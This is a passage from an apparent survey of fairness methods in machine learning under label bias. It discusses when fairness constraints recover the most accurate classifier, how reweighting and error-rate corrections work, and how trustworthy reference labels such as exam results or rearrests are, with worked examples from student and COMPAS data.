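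Massaging always uses the approach in the middle row. Exponentiated gradient reduction can change the overall pass rate, but it maximizes recorded accuracy under parity. With equal numbers of boys and girls, this makes the two groups' thresholds add up to 1. For example, the model might pass boys with at least a 40% chance of a recorded pass and girls with at least a 60% chance, because passing one more of each would then leave recorded accuracy unchanged. The model therefore fails some girls to make room for boys, although very few girls had an undeserved pass.

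The strength of the interventions may also have contributed. Lenders and Calders mostly used default settings, while ABCFair tests each method at strengths from weak to strong. A weak intervention may change mainly borderline predictions, which are the least reliable, while a strong one may also change predictions that were right. ABCFair's relative gap also shrinks when both pass rates rise by the same number of points, even though the difference between them stays the same.

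Chance could account for some of the disagreement. If a fifth of the 856 students are in the test set, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points. Ten methods moving in the same direction are weaker evidence than ten independent results, because they share the same students and the same guesses.

Adriaensen and colleagues made a third comparison on these data. Massaging, error parity and deleting the sex column scored better than their own method against the guesses, but worse against the exam results. This supports ABCFair's finding that methods rank differently on the two labels. Adriaensen and colleagues used the F1 score because few students failed, but passing everyone still gives an F1 score of about 0.90 for the "pass" label.

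The two benchmarks' results are therefore compatible. Interventions that mainly add passes can increase accuracy on the exam results, while interventions that take passes away from girls will usually reduce it. Neither study includes the pass rates needed to confirm that this happened.

### When a fairness constraint finds the best classifier

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when a fairness constraint makes a learning algorithm recover the classifier that is most accurate on the ideal labels. Their model has an advantaged group A with correct records and a disadvantaged group B. They assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate $\eta$ in each, with its errors spread evenly. A fraction $d_B$ of the deserving people in group B, chosen at random, are then recorded as refused. The training data may also leave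 out some members of B, at rates that depend on their true label.

Suppose a third of the applicants belong to B, the best classifier accepts half of each group, and $\eta$ is 20%. Then 80% of the people the classifier accepts deserve a yes, compared with 20% of those it refuses. If the bank wrongly refuses half of the deserving people in B, only 40% of the B applicants whom the best classifier accepts have a recorded yes. An algorithm that maximizes recorded accuracy will therefore refuse everyone in B.

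| Classifier | True positive rate on the record, A and B | Recorded accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% and 0% | 78.3% | 70% |
| Equal true positive rates | 80% and 80% | 75.0% | 80% |

The constraint lowers recorded accuracy by about 3 points and raises unbiased accuracy by 10. It works because the bank wrongly refused deserving people in B at random. Those who still have a recorded yes are a representative sample of all the deserving people in B, so the best classifier accepts 80% of them, as it does in A. Under the constraint, a classifier that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A, which would cause many errors on A's correct labels.

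This deterrent is strong enough only if group A is large and the labels are not too noisy. For label bias alone, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

$$r\,d_B < \frac{1-2\eta}{2(1-\eta)},$$

where $r$ is group B's share of the applicants. In the example, the left side is 0.17 and the right side is 0.375. If the condition fails, the classifier with the best recorded accuracy under the constraint refuses everyone in both groups. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Akpinar and colleagues' simulations show that a few hundred cases may be too few.

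Equalized odds doesn't work here, because the best classifier has a higher false positive rate in B when measured against the bank's decisions. Many of the people counted as false positives in B were deserving, but the bank refused them.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity fails under label bias too, but this appears to be an error when label bias is the only problem. Wrong labels don't change who applies, so the best classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies parity. A short calculation shows that enforcing parity recovers this classifier under exactly the same condition as enforcing equal true positive rates. Favier and colleagues also conclude that parity is a suitable target when the groups have equal ideal rates and the only problem is label bias. A simulated lending example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) supports their conclusion. The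 only two remedies that worked against biased labels were deleting the group column and enforcing demographic parity after training.

When people are missing from the data, even a perfect classifier accepts different shares of the groups that remain, so enforcing parity causes errors. If half of the deserving people in B are missing, for example, the model must accept undeserving people in B or refuse deserving people in A. Favier and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and use it to explain why Wick and colleagues' fair models overcompensated under selection bias.

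The next table shows which requirements recover the best classifier when the assumptions about the groups hold and group B isn't too large. It follows Blum and Stangl except for demographic parity under label bias.

| Requirement, applied to the biased data | Deserving people wrongly refused | Deserving people missing | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
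| Equalized odds | No | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting to equal recorded rates | Yes | Yes | No |

Reweighting fails in the last column because the two kinds of bias can cancel out in a group's positive rate. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of group B deserves a yes. The bank wrongly refuses half of those people, and two thirds of the undeserving people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are positive, which matches the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the deserving people have the wrong label.

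*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* builds on this work by looking at thresholds. Under these kinds of bias, the recorded chance of a yes is a simple function of the true chance, with a separate function for each group. As long as the function is increasing, people within a group stay in the same order and only the threshold is wrong. For example, if 40% of deserving people are wrongly refused, a threshold of 50% on the true chance becomes 30% on the recorded chance. Favier and colleagues warn that many amounts of bias can fit the same data, so a bank can't tell from its records alone which threshold is right.

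### Reweighting toward the unseen labels

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum assume that whoever assigned the labels tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. If the true labels satisfy demographic parity, this assumption implies that bias multiplies each person's odds of a positive label by a constant for their group. Giving each group's positive examples a suitable weight undoes this. Training on the weighted data is then equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people.

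The algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly training a classifier, measuring how far each group's rate is from the target, and adjusting the weights. The amount of bias therefore follows from the assumption that the true labels satisfy the chosen definition of fairness, not from the data.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on handwritten digits, where they knew the true labels. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and then encouraged the model to predict "2" for 10% of the images, which is the true rate. Accuracy on the true labels was 88.2% without a correction, 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. Reweighting closed about four fifths of the gap, but the researchers had supplied the correct rate. On five ordinary fairness datasets with only recorded labels, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy, as it usually does. When predicting high incomes,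 for instance, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%.

The constant-odds assumption doesn't fit a bank that refuses deserving people at random. If the bank refuses 40% of them, a 90% chance of deserving a yes becomes a 54% chance of a recorded yes, which divides the odds by 7.7. A 60% chance becomes 36%, which divides the odds by only 2.7, so no single weight can restore both probabilities.

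A single weight can still produce the right yes-or-no predictions if it puts the threshold at a true chance of 50%. In this example, that takes a weight of 2.33 on positive cases. A researcher who chooses the weight to equalize the groups' recorded rates gets 2.33 only if half of the group deserves a yes. If 80% do, the weight is 4.33, and the model accepts anyone with a true chance above 31%. Blum and Stangl's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has one of two chances, such as 20% or 80%, so nobody falls between 31% and 50%.

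Experiments on reweighing, the best-known method of this kind, have had mixed results. Favier and colleagues show that its formula exactly reverses a certain form of selection bias, but reweighing performed poorly under selection bias in their simulations. They suspect that their random forest responds weakly to weights. But Legast and colleagues later had good results using reweighing with a random forest.

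### Correcting for known or unknown error rates

If a bank knows how often its labels are wrong in each group, it can correct for the errors without a fairness constraint, as Adriaensen and colleagues do in ProbLog4Fairness. A neural network predicts the chance that a person deserves a yes, and a short logic program uses the group's error rates to convert this into the chance of a recorded yes. Training compares only the converted prediction with the recorded label. After training, the bank removes the program and uses the network's own prediction.

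On simulated data with the correct error rates, this method was about as accurate as training on the unbiased labels. It also preserved real differences between groups, while the methods that enforce parity removed them. On the student data it did not match training on the unbiased labels, and two simplified versions did better than the full one. One of them assumed no undeserved passes. That is nearly true of the ranking labels, where only 24 of the 856 students have an undeserved pass.

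The error rates for the student data came from the exam results, which a bank would not have. The bank could instead estimate its error rates from a reviewed sample. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that estimating the rate of wrongful refusals in a group to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires a sample containing 184 deserving members of that group. The bank could not avoid this by learning the error rates and the classifier together from the recorded labels, because different combinations of the two can fit the data equally well.

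*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026), a poster at a symposium affiliated with the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses the case of unknown error rates. Liou assumes that an ideal distribution exists and that errors have corrupted the labels at rates that depend on the group. Many ideal distributions could have produced the same recorded data, so Liou uses a minimax method, which looks for the classifier whose worst result across those distributions is as good as possible. According to the abstract, the quantity to minimize equals the recorded error minus a correction with an exact formula.

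A simple case shows how such a correction can arise. Suppose the only label errors are random wrongful refusals of deserving people in group B, and let $T$ be the classifier's true positive rate in B on the recorded labels. Then

$$P(\hat{Y}\neq Z^*) = P(\hat{Y}\neq Y) - \frac{d_B}{1-d_B}\,(2T-1)\,P(Y=1 \text{ and group B}).$$

In the bank example, the best classifier has a recorded error of 25% and a true error of 20%. The classifier that refuses everyone in group B has a recorded error of 21.7% and a true error of 30%. If the bank knows only that $d_B$ is between 0 and 50%, the worst-case error is 25% for the best classifier and 30% for the other, so a bank using a minimax rule would still choose the best classifier.

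The choice depends on how much bias the bank considers possible. If it rules out values of $d_B$ above about 29%, the bank would use the same rule to choose the classifier that refuses everyone in B. This example simplifies Liou's method, but any worst-case approach needs some limit on the possible distributions.

According to the abstract, Liou's methods were fairer and more accurate on the unbiased distribution than training without a constraint. The tests used semi-synthetic data, so they show only that the approach can work when the error is of the assumed type. It could still fail when human prejudice depends on more than group membership.

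### When fairness still has a cost

With enough data, a fairness-constrained model can't be more accurate on the reference labels than the best unconstrained model trained on those labels. When researchers find that fairness improves accuracy, they are comparing the fairness intervention with a model trained on biased labels. There is no trade-off if the most accurate classifier for the reference labels already satisfies the constraint.

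Demographic parity can lower accuracy even when both groups have the same share of deserving people. Suppose 60% of each of two equally large groups deserve a loan. The bank's data identify exactly who they are in group A but are useless for group B. The most accurate classifier accepts the deserving 60% of A and everyone in B, since each person in B is more likely than not to deserve a loan, and it is right 80% of the time. Under demographic parity, the bank does best by accepting 60% of each group, choosing at random in B, which lowers accuracy to 76%. Better data on group B would reduce this loss, but a different fairness method would not.

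If the groups' ideal rates differ, parity also reduces accuracy, as in Wick and colleagues' experiment with unequal groups and weak bias. Recorded data can sometimes show that the rates must differ. In an example by Favier and colleagues, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. If bias depends only on sex and the deserved label, no man's label can be wrong, so the men's ideal rate is their recorded rate of 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so bias can have removed the label from at most a third of deserving women. The women's recorded rate is 27%, so their ideal rate is at most 41%. Label bias of this kind can't explain the whole gap between the recorded rates, although unequal access to education might.

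Some definitions of fairness don't require equal rates. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) studies the requirement that a risk score mean the same thing in every group. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group should have a positive true label. A model that outputs the exact chance of a positive true label meets this requirement, so the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy. But that chance is hard to learn from biased labels.

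Even where equal acceptance rates are the right target, they do little to determine who is accepted. If 60% of a group deserve acceptance and a model accepts 60% of the group, its accuracy on that group can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, because each undeserving person it accepts takes the place of a deserving one. Moving a group's threshold selects the right people only if the model ranks them correctly.

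The student guesses probably break that condition. Boys who studied very little received undeserved fails more than twice as often as boys who studied more. A model trained on those labels is likely to rank the boys who studied very little near the bottom. A slightly lower threshold for boys would then mostly pass those who studied more and still fail many who studied very little, the group the guessers misjudged most often.

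## What must be true of the second label

In the ABCFair benchmark, fairer models were more accurate when measured against students' exam results. That matters to a school or a bank only if four assumptions hold. The exam results must measure what the decision should depend on. Any errors in them must not favour one sex. The 856 students must resemble the people the model will be used on, and the volunteers' bias must resemble the bias in the records used to train it. Nobody can prove the first two assumptions, because nobody observes the ideal label. Sariola and colleagues call truly unbiased labelling infeasible for most tasks, including hiring and loans. But researchers can look for signs that an assumption is wrong, and calculate how wrong it would have to be to change a result.

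### A label for the right thing

Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the measurements people can make (the observed space). An employer may care about an applicant's knowledge of the job but see only years of experience. A reference label is also a measurement, so researchers who replace the volunteers' guesses with exam results have a better measurement but still don't observe ability itself. To treat the exam results as the truth, they must accept an axiom Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". It holds that people who are alike in the relevant qualities also look alike in the measurements, up to a small error.

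Whether an exam measures the right quality depends on the decision it is used for. Friedler and colleagues describe a college that could admit students for what they have achieved by the time they apply, or for the potential they were born with. Exam results suit the first policy much better than the second. Suppose 5% of students failed but would have passed with the private lessons that others had. For a college that cares about potential, at least 5% of the labels are wrong, even if the teachers graded perfectly. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who traces such disagreements to different views of when in a person's life society should level the playing field.

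Rearrest is a worse stand-in for reoffending, because it also depends on the police. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing is not a major cause of racial differences in arrests. A researcher who has to use arrests as the reference label could therefore justify using arrests for violent crime more easily than using all arrests.

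More careful record-keeping doesn't help if the label measures the wrong thing. For this reason, Bakalar and colleagues leave the choice of label out of their definition of label bias and refer readers to *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which adapts social scientists' methods for testing measurements. One test is for reliability, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose rating from a statistical model was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so the rating was probably measuring something else. The Portuguese school data contain two earlier grades for each course, which allow a rough version of this test. A changed grade isn't always an error, though, because a student who moves from 9 to 11 may have learned something.

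The other tests are for validity, whether the measurement captures the intended quality. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds and treat each as a matter of degree. Applied to the exam results, they lead to questions like these:

| Kind of validity | Question about the exam results |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible to someone who knows the students? |
| Content | Does the exam cover the abilities that matter for the decision? |
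| Convergent | Do the results agree with a trusted measure, such as a national exam? |
| Discriminant | Do they also reflect something irrelevant, such as behaviour in class? |
| Predictive | Do boys and girls with the same grade do equally well the next year? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit established findings, such as the harm from frequent absences? |
| Consequential | What happens to students if schools act on these results? |

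The predictive question is probably the most useful for a fairness benchmark. If boys with a grade of 9 do better the next year than girls with a 9, the teachers may have graded boys too harshly. Jacobs and Wallach note that the health care algorithm that used costs to estimate illness failed a test of this kind.

Agreement between two measures can be misleading when both share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that also use arrests, which would give a false sense of security. The same problem can arise when a language model supplies the reference labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, and links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. Two language models trained on similar text may agree because they share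 a bias, so their agreement is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

Even a valid label involves a choice of values. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, describe accuracy as "label alignment". They argue that if discrimination shaped the labels, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is really one between fairness and past unfairness. A reference label weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because unbiased accuracy is still alignment with a label that somebody chose. Scoring against exam results implies that a school should treat two students with the same mark alike. Cooper and Abrams use affirmative action to argue that strict equality isn't always fair, since a group may need extra help to make up for past disadvantage. Someone who agrees could accept that every exam result is correct and still reject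 exam results as the standard for admissions.

### Errors that follow group lines

A reference label can contain errors and still be useful for comparing models, but it matters whether those errors differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. If a ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so collecting more profiles would not correct the comparison between the sexes.

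To see how much such errors can affect a comparison between two models, let $r$ be the share of cases in which the reference label $Z$ differs from the ideal label $Z^*$. Let $G_Z$ be model A's accuracy minus model B's when measured on $Z$, and $G_{Z^*}$ the same difference on $Z^*$. As in any paired comparison, the cases on which the models agree cancel out. In a disputed case, a wrong reference label turns a point for one model into a point for the other, which moves the difference by two. With $m$ as the share of cases in which the models disagree and the label is also wrong, this gives

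$$|G_{Z^*}-G_Z| \le 2m \le 2r.$$

Suppose two models disagree on 70 of 1,000 applicants. The reference label matches model A in 50 of these cases and model B in 20, so A leads by 3 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows how this lead changes if some of the 70 labels are wrong.

| Wrong labels among the 70 | A correct | B correct | A's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 3 points |
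| 10, all favouring A | 40 | 30 | 1 point |
| 20, all favouring A | 30 | 40 | −1 point |
| 20, half favouring each model | 50 | 20 | 3 points |

With 10 wrong labels, $m$ is 1% and the difference can shift by at most 2 points, so A is better no matter which cases are mislabeled. With 20, the difference can shift by up to 4 points, which may reverse A's lead. A researcher who doubts the reference label can ask a second expert to review only the 70 disputed cases.

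Purely random errors in the reference labels only shrink the measured difference, as they do in recorded labels. If 5% of all reference labels were wrong at random, a measured lead of 3 points would on average correspond to a true lead of about 3.3 points.

Comparisons of fairness interventions are especially vulnerable to errors in the second label that differ by group, because these errors can add up instead of cancelling. Suppose an intervention on the student data mostly changes boys from "fail" to "pass". Its predictions then differ from the unmodified model's mainly for boys whom the intervention passes and the unmodified model fails. If teachers gave some of those boys undeserved passes, every such error favours the intervention. If teachers were too harsh on boys, the errors favour the unmodified model.

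Among 856 students, a 3-point lead is a net difference of about 26 students, so 13 wrong exam results could erase it. That is less than 4% of the 346 boys who passed, and there is plenty of room for lenient or harsh decisions near the pass mark of 10 out of 20. Small leads on this dataset are therefore fragile even before considering sampling error.

### How wrong the label has to be

When nobody can review the disputed cases, a researcher can still calculate how many wrong labels would change the conclusion, and let readers judge whether that many are likely. This is called sensitivity analysis. Fogliato and colleagues used it to calculate a range for the false negative rate of COMPAS, and also applied it to other measures.

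COMPAS had passed a common test of calibration, which checks whether defendants with the same score are rearrested equally often in each racial group. Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many white defendants would need to have reoffended without being rearrested for COMPAS to fail the test for actual reoffending. Twenty would be enough in the extreme case where all of them had a score of 8 out of 10, the score at which the gap between the groups was already largest. If at most about 10% of the white reoffenders at any score had escaped arrest, it would take 30. In a different version of the test, COMPAS could fail if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, and at 7% it seemed to fail regardless of which defendants they were.

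The method can also weaken a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. If 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, the tool would have been calibrated. Those 1,001 would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders, so a fairly small difference in the chance of arrest could explain the entire apparent overestimate.

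Assuming so little leaves a wide range of possible values. COMPAS had an AUROC of about 0.69 for white defendants when measured against rearrests. If another 5% of them had reoffended undetected, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If another 12% had, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but they can be wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' limits with a general computer method that makes it easy to switch assumptions. It also warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can be dangerously misleading. For example, a researcher who assumes that the police miss the same share of reoffenders in every group will get a reassuringly narrow range, but that assumption rules out the very bias being studied.

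Cooper and Abrams suggest another approach, a Bayesian prior on past unfairness, which assigns a probability to each possible amount of bias. In the example with 70 disputed applicants, a researcher might think it 50% likely that none of the labels are wrong, 30% likely that 10 wrongly favour A, and 20% likely that 20 do. Model A then has an 80% chance of being better, and its expected lead falls from 3 points to 1.6. These probabilities are opinions, and Cooper and Abrams acknowledge that such a model makes its own assumptions. But a reader can repeat the calculation with other probabilities, which is better than silently assuming the reference label has no errors.

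### Equal group rates as evidence

Researchers often argue that a reference label is fair by showing that groups receive positive labels at similar rates. Lenders mentions that girls' and boys' pass rates differ by only 3.5 points, and Legast and colleagues chose their datasets partly because the gaps between groups were small.

Similar pass rates are weak evidence that labels are unbiased, because biased labels can also produce them. If 90% of girls and 81% of boys deserve to pass, and teachers wrongly fail a tenth of the deserving girls, both groups have a pass rate of 81%. The measured gaps are also uncertain. With 428 students of each sex, a gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for boys to a 9-point advantage for girls.

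The more serious objection is that the argument is circular. It relies on the "we're all equal" assumption to show that the labels are fair, and researchers then use those labels to test interventions, many of which rely on the same assumption.

Friedler and colleagues' two axioms, that the measurements are right and that the groups are equal, usually call for different interventions. If the measurements are right and the groups differ, forcing equal rates is unfair to some individuals. If the groups are equal and the measurements are skewed, relying on the measurements discriminates. A researcher who trusts the reference labels because the groups look equal has assumed both axioms. Friedler and colleagues describe this as an unusual special case, in which a method that treats groups equally can also treat similar individuals alike. A benchmark built on this case leaves out the situations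 where these goals conflict.

Legast and colleagues' work shows how hard it is to apply the assumption consistently. They treat the Portuguese course, which has a 5.7-point gap, as a fair world when measuring how bias affects ordinary models. But they exclude it when comparing interventions, because "we're all equal" does not hold there. They suggest that this gap could be a form of historical bias that leads girls to do better at school. The Open University science course, which has a 2.5-point gap, stays in the comparison. The standard errors of these gaps are about 2.9 and 1.5 points, so chance alone could explain why one dataset seems to satisfy the assumption and the other does not.

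Legast and colleagues acknowledge that real data may contain some bias, but argue that they can still compare a given fair world with distorted copies of it. This justifies a conditional claim that, if these labels were right, reweighing would recover them better than massaging would under selection bias. It doesn't support the claim that the labels are right, or that reweighing would do as well in a world where the groups differ.

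Stating an assumption openly also lets others change it. Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers vary their assumptions about values the way they already vary mathematical ones, and quote the economist Edward Leamer: "an inference is not believable if it is fragile". Starting from Legast and colleagues' balanced student data, other researchers could remove students to create gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points, treat each version as the fair world, and rerun the same interventions, much as Wick and colleagues tested the COMPAS data with both equal and unequal rates. Users of an intervention need to know if it wins at a gap of zero but loses at a gap of 10.

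The reasoning is no longer circular if the evidence for fairness comes from something other than the rates. In the age-discrimination experiment it comes from the design, and blind grading is another source. A third is a question-by-question analysis of the exam. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students. Such studies compare students from different groups who have the same overall score. If one group does unusually badly on a question, the question may be measuring familiarity with a culture instead of ability. This method can't detect a bias that affects every question equally, but it doesn't require the groups to have the same average score.

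### From these cases to others

Results measured against an accurate reference label can still be wrong for a different population. The student data cover only two schools, and the age-discrimination experiment covers only four kinds of job. In the Open University data, Legast and colleagues kept only the later attempt of students who had repeated a course. The first attempts were probably mostly failures or withdrawals, so dropping them may make the courses look easier than they were.

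A difference in population matters most when an intervention helps some people and harms others. Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by 6 points among students who study for less than two hours a week and lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. These effects cancel out overall if 25% of students study that little. In the dataset, about 32% do, so the intervention would raise overall accuracy by about half a point. At a school where only 10% do, it would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points.

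A school can check this if researchers report accuracy separately for such subgroups. It can then weight the results by its own proportions, just as weighting corrects for a subsample that isn't random. This works only for characteristics recorded in the data and subgroups that appear there. It can't account for refused applicants in a bank's repayment data, or for students with a final grade of 0, whom Lenders and Calders excluded.

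### Bias of the same kind

The recorded labels also need to contain the kind of bias present where a model will be used. This is a common worry about injected bias, but it also applies to the volunteers' guesses, because a teacher or loan officer has more information than a volunteer, different incentives and possibly different prejudices.

The amount of bias can matter as much as its source. On the ranking labels, a method that reverses boys' "fail" labels at random is right 58% of the time. If only 20% of a bank's refusals in the disadvantaged group are wrong, the same method would be right only 20% of the time there. A bank that chose the method because it did well on the student data would then be adopting a harmful intervention.

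This assumption is in some ways the easiest of the four to check. If the bank has experts review 100 randomly chosen refusals from the group and finds that 20 are wrong, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the bank can be confident that its situation differs from that of the students. It should also look at whose refusals were wrong, because adding the same bonus for everyone in the group won't work well if the errors mainly affect one neighbourhood or age group. Such a review burdens the applicants as well as the bank. Cooper and Abrams warn that collecting extra data on disadvantaged groups can increase the surveillance of people who already face more of it than others.

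Bias can also change after the review. Bakalar and colleagues note that methods which allow for wrong labels often assume known group rates or a known cause of the errors, assumptions that are hard to defend on a platform where some users try to evade the rules. A bank that retrains its loan officers has a milder version of this problem, because the error rates from last year's review may no longer apply.

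Using only the student data, researchers can get some idea of how well a result transfers by scoring the interventions separately for each of the three conditions under which the volunteers guessed. The groups are small, so only large differences would be informative. But if the best intervention for one group of volunteers were clearly worse than doing nothing for another, a bank would have little reason to expect it to work on its loan officers' decisions.
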